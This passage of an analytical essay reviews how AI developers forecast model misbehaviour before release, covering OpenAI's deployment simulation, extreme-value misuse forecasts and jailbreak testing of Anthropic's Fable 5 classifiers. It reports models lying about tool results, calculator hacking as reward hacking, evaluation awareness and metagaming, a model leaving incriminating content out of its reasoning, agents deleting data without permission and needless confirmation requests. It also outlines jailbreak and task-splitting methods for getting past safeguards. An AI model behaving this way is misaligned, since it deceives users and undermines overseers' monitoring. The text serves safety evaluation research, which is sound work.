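The main tests concerned misuse. A version of Claude trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, all designed to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues divided these into small sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, to represent a safety test, and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000, to represent a deployment. They used the small sets to forecast how risky the riskiest query in the large sets would be for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic had developed them from. They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the small set instead of a line to the top ten.

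Across all these sizes, the line's forecasts for the riskiest query had a mean absolute log error of 1.7, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. The logarithms are base 10, so these errors correspond to forecasts that are wrong by factors of about 50 and 250. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%.

The paper's most quoted result, given in its introduction, is that 86% of misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This figure applies only to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all sizes, the proportion was 72%. Since the mean error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The 86% is also based on only 76 forecasts at most, because there were 19 questions and four models, and a set of 100,000 queries can be split into 900 and 90,000 only once.

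Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and the aggregate risk. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once. It can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

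| Forecast | What the team measured | Mean log error, line | Mean log error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query, misuse | probability of one fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misuse | probability of a key word in that sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | probability of the fixed sentence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Riskiest system prompt, misaligned actions | probability of the bad option in a multiple-choice question | 0.06 | 0.12 |
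| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned actions | the same | 1.05 | 4.10 |

In the misaligned-action tests, the team asked models about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying themselves elsewhere, and varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model). The 0.06 error is less impressive than it looks, because choosing between two options often gives large probabilities, which leave less room for error on a logarithmic scale. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the small set has made the bad option more likely than not. In those cases, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

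Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of an exact sentence because Jones and colleagues could calculate it without sampling any answers. But a model can phrase the same information in many ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The forecasts had a mean log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the riskiest query in deployment would be no worse than the riskiest in the test. When the riskiest query's probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four.

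The forecasts were less useful for choosing which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast gave the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Forecast accuracy rose to 79% when the risks from the two choices differed by a factor of more than 100.

In all these experiments, the small and large sets came from the same distribution. For each misuse question, one model wrote all the queries from the same instructions. The experiments therefore test whether forecasts from a small set hold for a set up to about 1,000 times larger. They don't test prediction across time, as a date split would, or prediction for new users or attackers who adapt to the model. In the nerve-agent example, the researcher who found a working prompt on 20 May might have used a technique unlike any in the developer's test queries.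 Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, then updating the forecast as real queries come in. That could help with ordinary use, which probably changes gradually, but much less with a new jailbreak.

### Estimating probabilities too small to count

The method needs elicitation probabilities for many queries, and counting bad answers is an expensive way to get them. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), estimating a small probability p with a relative error of η takes about this many samples:

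1/(η²p)

For a probability of one in a million and an error of 10%, that is 100 million answers to a single query.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal, and sample answers from it. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If 40% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 4,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's probability of a harmful answer is 0.4/4,000, or one in 10,000.

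This works only if the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If it is too different, a few answers with huge weights dominate the estimate. The team blended the two versions, or switched back to the original after the first few words, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

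Angell and colleagues checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The comparison therefore doesn't support their much smaller estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have for leading commercial models. The team tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

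Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated risk. The team had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original would have missed nearly all the risk. Picking the worst of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the risk, but ordinary sampling on the worst rewordings gave similar figures.

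Angell and colleagues then forecast the risk from queries they hadn't measured. If a fraction F of the test queries have a risk no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is:

1 − Fⁿ

The forecasts matched the measured risks well, but the test was easy. The team assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to the test set at random and the rest to the deployment set, so nearly every request had rewordings in both, which is a form of leakage. A fairer split would have kept all the rewordings of a request in the same set. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the riskiest query in the test set, because F is then 1 and the forecast risk is zero.

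Other sampling methods search for risky inputs instead of risky answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrated sampling on the variants of maths problems that a model tends to get wrong, then corrected for the oversampling. It estimated failure rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Among models that scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

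*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. The method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. The tester can estimate each stage from a modest sample. With as few as 200 evaluations per estimate, the team measured how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But it generated the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of words, and it warns that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

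### Training a model to fail predictably

Most of this work treats the model as fixed and tries to improve the forecast. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) instead change the model so that Jones and colleagues' line fits it better.

The researchers first identified three sources of error in the forecasts. The first is chance variation in which queries end up in the test. With ten points and the usual convention for their shares, this variation raises forecasts on average, which is consistent with the finding that the method underestimated in only 34% of cases. The second source of error is that the riskiest scores can curve away from a straight line. The third is a rare, risky kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the test, which makes the forecast too low.

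Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were also too low on real prompts. They took ChatGPT users' messages that had been marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of 11 models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, the true figure was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

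In training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. Each time, they used the test set to forecast the riskiest deployment scores, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could become more predictable by becoming reliably bad, so they blocked adjustments that would raise a risk score. In a trial with a fixed split and without this safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

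In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. The team trained it on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. Each test set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891. About 0.3% of prompts were especially strong attacks, so most test sets contained none, while the deployment sets usually contained at least one. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to keep the password, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than six.

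Training for predictability also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts became accurate for a risk that was by then close to zero. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from squeezing the scores closer together, which shrinks the errors without making the line any straighter. In a harder version of the game, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but after the authors rescaled the scores to roughly their original spread, the error was five times larger than before training. They treat this result as a diagnostic because other ways of rescaling would give different figures.

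A gentler version of the training, which limits how far the scores can move, reduced the squared error in the same game by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after rescaling. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out prompt sets.

Other runs went less well. In a simulated grid with rare traps, training for predictability reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher reward did about as well, with a factor of 15. The first run on an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the error by a factor of only 1.44, because the model already leaked the password on many prompts and the training was too short. The first runs on toxic prompts improved the forecasts but damaged the models, which answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence for the method. Models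 trained with the gentler version on the same kind of prompts answered 79 of 80 ordinary questions normally.

Training against a score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version in none.

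### When the test lacks a kind of input

Suppose that in the invented example above, one query in 100,000 is in a rare dialect for which the safeguards work only half the time. The test of 999 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these. The forecast from the line would still be that the riskiest of a million queries has a 1 in 15 chance of a bad answer, but about ten of the million would have a 1 in 2 chance. Fitting the line more carefully wouldn't help if the scores for ordinary queries carry no information about the dialect.

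Training for predictability can help if the developer knows about the dialect and includes it in the training data. In the password game, the forecasts were accurate even though most of the test sets lacked the strong attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a harsher split, with only the mildest family of prompts in every test set and only the other families in every deployment set. Before training, this split raised the average squared error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same split lowered it to 0.46. But the model had trained on prompts from all the families, so the attacks were missing only from the test sets.

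Nobody appears to have tested what happens when a kind of input is missing from both the training data and the test sets, as a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet would be. Training can lower the scores of the risky inputs it includes, and some of that protection may carry over to new ones, but the method doesn't ensure this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a small difference between the test and deployment distributions can produce an arbitrarily large forecast error if the deployment is big enough. A direct experiment would leave one family of attacks out of both the training data and the test sets, then add it to the deployment sets. Until someone runs it, a good forecast from a model trained this way is evidence only about the kinds of input its developer thought to include.

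## Forecasts checked against real use at OpenAI

A developer with an earlier model already in use can take real conversations with that model and see how a new one replies, rather than guess what people will ask it. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They used it at OpenAI to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, and then measured how often it did.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

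Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 for help planning a trip and, after two replies, asks about visas. The researchers delete everything after the visa question and have GPT-5.4 answer it. The full procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
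3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Freeze the graders, which are written instructions that tell a language model how to recognise each category. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category, and the developer can publish it before release.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

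Because the sample is uniform, difficult requests appear in it about as often as they do in real use. A test made only of difficult requests can show how a model handles them, but not how common they are.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so the user never responds to the new model. The team simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

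The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

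Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were outcome-blinded, meaning the team fixed them before seeing the real rates. The analyses of earlier releases are retrospective. They are weaker evidence because the researchers could have adjusted their method, even unintentionally, to suit rates they already knew.

### Which problems would grow?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already reports in its system cards. It uses real conversations chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three changes of model.

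In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

The gap between the methods depends partly on extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 cases right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the outcome-blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

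Selecting only the large changes also favours whichever method is better at detecting change, and nobody can make that selection before release. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

### How close were the rates?

The team also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release.

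That high correlation is easy to achieve because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation, but repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have given 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods.

The table shows ten of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
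|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning that it is being evaluated | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
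| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. The rate of lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. But it missed the rise in emotional reliance, and it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

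The registered test scored the forecasts by likelihood, averaged over the categories. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). So the study provides no evidence that the simulation forecasts better overall than assuming the rates won't change.

This average depends heavily on a few common categories. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. It would have been ahead overall if the average had left out fabricated facts, and much further behind if it had left out lying about tools.

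The simulation beat the previous rate as a forecast more often in categories where the rate had changed substantially. It came closer to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the previous rate was already nearly right.

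One way to reduce such a bias is to simulate both models and multiply the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. The paper gives both simulated rates for nine categories of GPT-5.4. For those categories, the average error (as a geometric mean) would have been a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for the old model's real rates. This calculation uses very few categories and was made with the outcomes known, so it only suggests that the method is worth trying on the next release.

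### The forecasts in the system card

OpenAI had also published an earlier set of forecasts when it released the model, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The card gives the share of replies expected to comply with each of 11 content policies. It forecast 99.9534% compliance for harassment, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The later paper reported an actual rate of 63.4 per 100,000.

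Ten of the 11 published forecasts were too low, the exception being the one for help with violent wrongdoing. The median error was a factor of about 1.9. OpenAI had written in the card that it expected real rates to be lower than the forecasts, because the forecasts ignored safeguards outside the model.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed its measurements between the card and the paper. The card gives a rate of 59.5 per 100,000 for sexual content from GPT-5.2, while the paper gives 88.7.

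The card also says, without giving a number, that OpenAI thought "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely after the release, especially in the categories that worried it most. Extremism then rose by a factor of about 5.6, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, and lying about tools rose by a factor of 3.2. It's unclear whether this contradicts the claim, because OpenAI didn't define "very significant" or list the categories it had in mind. It may not count a fivefold rise in something very rare as very significant.

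### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and class it as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training rewards it instead of doing the task as intended.

The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to be nearly solved, but the rate roughly tripled. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

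To find out where the errors came from, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 after its release on a sample of its own real conversations. The model and conversations matched real use, so any remaining gap between simulated and real results had to come from the simulated environment or chance. They also compared the model's simulated replies to old conversations with its simulated replies to new ones, which isolates the effect of changes in what people ask.

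The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. The two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled out, so reducing only one could make some forecasts worse.

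Changes in what people ask still affect the accuracy of the forecasts. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, 40 days before measurement of GPT-5.4 began. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

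### What the registration can support

The team filed its first forecasts and hypotheses with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on 6 March 2026. The paper describes this as before GPT-5.4's release, but the system card is dated 5 March, and *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same date for the release. The measurement period was supposed to start seven days after release and began on 12 March, which also implies a 5 March release. A time-zone difference might explain the discrepancy. It matters little for the scoring, since the team still filed six days before the measurement period began.

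The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, more than three weeks after the measurement period had ended. They kept the same categories, hypotheses, measurement period and tests, and report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The revised forecasts were therefore made after release but without knowledge of the outcomes. The only evidence for that second point is the team's own report, because OpenAI already had the real conversations.

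After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the rates implied by the Challenging Prompts baseline, and for the previous-model baseline they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Each mistake made its baseline look worse than it was, so correcting them made the simulation compare less favorably.

| Analysis | p, compared with the previous model's rates | p, compared with Challenging Prompts |
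|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The copying error alone reversed the result of the first comparison. The simulation had a worse average score than the previous model's rates, but the wrong figure made it appear better.

The p-values come from an exact sign-flip test. If neither method were better, the difference in score for each category would be equally likely to favour either one. With nine categories, there are 2⁹, or 512, ways to assign the signs. In the final analysis, 24 of them gave an average difference at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

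This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues warn against calling it confirmatory. In a confirmatory test, researchers fix the analysis before they know the results, but here the team set the final baseline afterwards. The correction was plainly needed, but the team might have looked less hard for mistakes if the first result had been disappointing. The p-value of 0.006 came from a blinded analysis, but that analysis used the faulty baseline, so it can't replace the corrected one.

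The result is also fragile. Two more sign patterns at least as extreme as the observed one would have pushed the p-value above 0.05, and a standard correction for testing two hypotheses would lower the threshold to 0.025. The test treats the nine categories as independent, though a single flaw in the simulation can shift several of them together. This was also the secondary hypothesis. The primary one, that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates, was not supported. Testing a new release with the corrected baseline registered in advance would be more informative than any further analysis of GPT-5.4.

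### Problems not yet on the list

Forecasts for 20 known categories can't reveal a new one. The third registered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. An automated audit of the real conversations found none, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

This threshold assumes that the audit catches every new kind of behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, which the paper calls perfect recall. If the audit detected only half of the cases and still had to detect ten, the threshold would double. Even with perfect recall, a problem just below the threshold would occur almost 29,000 times a day on a service that gives a billion replies daily.

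The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test.

A different OpenAI monitor, which checks the company's own coding agents, did worse with unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes removing one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a problem nobody had thought of. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but it placed fewer than half of them at the severity level that people mainly review. The monitor and the audit may differ in sensitivity, but the result suggests that perfect recall is a generous assumption.

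### Whether the model can tell

Another reason to replay real conversations is that models often recognise artificial tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make a model behave better in testing than in use. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. Traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations the model mistook for tests came from users trying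 out its abilities or doing schoolwork.

This first measure shows whether a model can spot a test when asked, but the model may not think about being tested while working. So the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations.

The third measure was metagaming, in which the model reasons about how people will grade or oversee it. It occurred in 62% to 76% of alignment-test samples and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

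These results are good evidence that ordinary replayed conversations look real to the model, but the comparison used GPT-5.2 to continue its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that another model began, and it might detect the change in style. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum post added that tool errors and other surprises, such as a changed file, can make models mention testing in both real and simulated use.

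### Simulating agents

Replaying conversations is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its next step may depend on files, web services and the results of hundreds of earlier actions. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

The team had another model simulate the tools' responses and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had this extra information, compared with 11.6% without it. Random guessing would produce a 50% error rate.

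The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, and the simulated version may look less convincing to another judge. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a newer model judged a new set of continuations, and the simulated version won 42% of the time.

The GPT-5.6 card also roughly checks a forecast of agent behavior against real use. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored employees' use of Sol, it saw increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed sessions came from a near-final version of Sol, so the forecast partly relied on early data from the new model.

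In September, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But OpenAI's graders identify misbehaviour partly from a model's written reasoning, and the company found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour the graders missed. According to the news site Transformer, the outside tester Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its own, more traditional tests were also weak evidence either way, because Astra had higher evaluation awareness.

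### Can outsiders do it?

Researchers without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 of these chats.

The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They picked the better of two models in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Chats at least two years old are therefore informative, but not enough to rely on for a single comparison.

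In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) checked forecasts for five models against real use and found that 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Using WildChat, they also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, though the original chats were with older models.

Forecast errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents than in the others. The six are fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools, calculator hacking, misreporting finished work and promising to work in the background. A few extreme cases could inflate that figure, but a likelihood-based measure also showed significantly larger errors. The likely reason is that WildChat contains little agent work. About 67% of the sampled chats had no more than two user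 messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the graders lost access to it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that both covered, their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. They suggest that both methods may detect a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that ordinary faults such as overconfidence may drive Petri's overall scores. Neither ranking shows how accurate WildChat forecasts are for other companies' models, because nobody has compared the forecasts with those companies' real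 traffic.

### Forecasts that nobody scored

OpenAI published a second set of forecasts with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, calling the method "still experimental" and warning of sometimes significant biases. It never properly scored these forecasts against real use because, as it explained in the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed the simulation so much that they were no longer comparable with the real rates. It promised to prioritize such checks in future.

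The forecast for harassment fell by 85%, from about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models in that category. Nearly all of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in measurement. A scorer comparing the two cards would have concluded that harassment itself had fallen.

OpenAI checked the updated simulation by running GPT-5.5 on its own real conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These results are encouraging for the environment, which caused the worst errors for GPT-5.4, but they don't test a forecast of a new model. The GPT-5.6 card reports no calculator hacking in the simulation. Given the 21-fold error for GPT-5.4, that result should be checked against real traffic before the problem is considered solved.

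As developers keep improving their methods, old forecasts will become hard to score. Developers could avoid this by archiving each version of the simulation and its graders, then running the archived graders on a sample of traffic after release. This would take more computing time.

### What the simulation leaves out

The GPT-5.4 forecasts cover only part of the model's use. The study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the programming interface (API) through which other companies build products, the coding tool Codex, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Misbehaviour could be more or less common in any of these than in the conversations studied. For instance, people may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive.

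The method also can't measure the risk of rare catastrophes. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Extreme-value forecasts are meant for such risks, but they too depend on which queries the developer has, and conversations collected before release won't include jailbreaks invented afterwards.

Replaying old conversations also won't capture people who start using a model for something new. The GPT-5 series models were similar enough that old conversations resembled new ones fairly well, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that this would hold for a model with very different abilities or tools. For example, if a new feature lets a model make purchases, there are no earlier conversations with that feature to replay. Because the simulation stops after one reply, it also can't show how a user and a new model would influence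 each other over weeks.

OpenAI also chose the categories. None of the 20 covers ordinary flattery, which led the company to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The audit for new problems might catch flattery, but only if its instructions count it as misbehaviour.

OpenAI also controls the conversations and the graders, and it publishes only aggregate rates. Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses about half of all harassment in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can look exact even though both measured rates are about half the true ones. An independent team could check for this by grading a random sample of the real conversations by hand, if OpenAI gave it access under suitable privacy rules.

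## Safeguard and misuse claims compared with later events

OpenAI could score its own forecasts because it has the conversations. Outsiders don't have them, but they can still check some claims about safeguards and misuse, because a researcher who bypasses a safeguard or a company that is attacked can see the failure directly. Even the best-known cases rarely show clearly whether a claim was right, usually because the developer never said what would count as a failure.

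### Claude Fable 5: the claims of 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen its traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's main claim in the launch post was that these safeguards were robust enough for a general release. It set no threshold for this, so it is hard to say what would refute the claim. The system card, published the same day, contains two narrower claims about hacking that are easier to score.

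Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 helps an attacker with cyber tasks no more than the older Opus 4.8 would. It based this on tests in which the classifiers fired consistently, so that Opus 4.8 did the work. The claim would be false if bypassing the classifiers revealed more hacking skill than Opus 4.8 has.

The other is that the classifiers should "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Red teams attack a system to test it. The card doesn't define "hold up", but Anthropic was clearly most worried about universal jailbreaks, which it defined in two slightly different ways. A footnote to Anthropic's launch post defines one as any prompt, script or other tooling that lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. The card defines one as a jailbreak that unblocks "most or all" cyber tasks at once. A technique that worked on 60% of tasks would meet the card's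 definition but perhaps not the footnote's.

### What the evidence was worth

The 1,000 hours of outside attacks that Anthropic cited in the launch post are less direct evidence than they sound. According to the card, participants in a public competition made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equated with roughly 1,000 hours of effort. They attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, but did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task.

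A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. At the public competition's pace, 2,000 submissions would take about 20 hours of work, though the private testers may well have spent longer on each one. Anthropic also conceded that participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it.

Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and split a task into harmless-looking pieces. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards and 73% on Opus 4.7. This large drop is probably the best evidence in the card that the new classifiers worked.

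Some outside testers got further. Trajectory Labs used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, after spending five days adapting an attack it had developed against an earlier version. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. They warned that these were interim results from a compressed test, and that the time they took did not show how robust the safeguards were compared with others.

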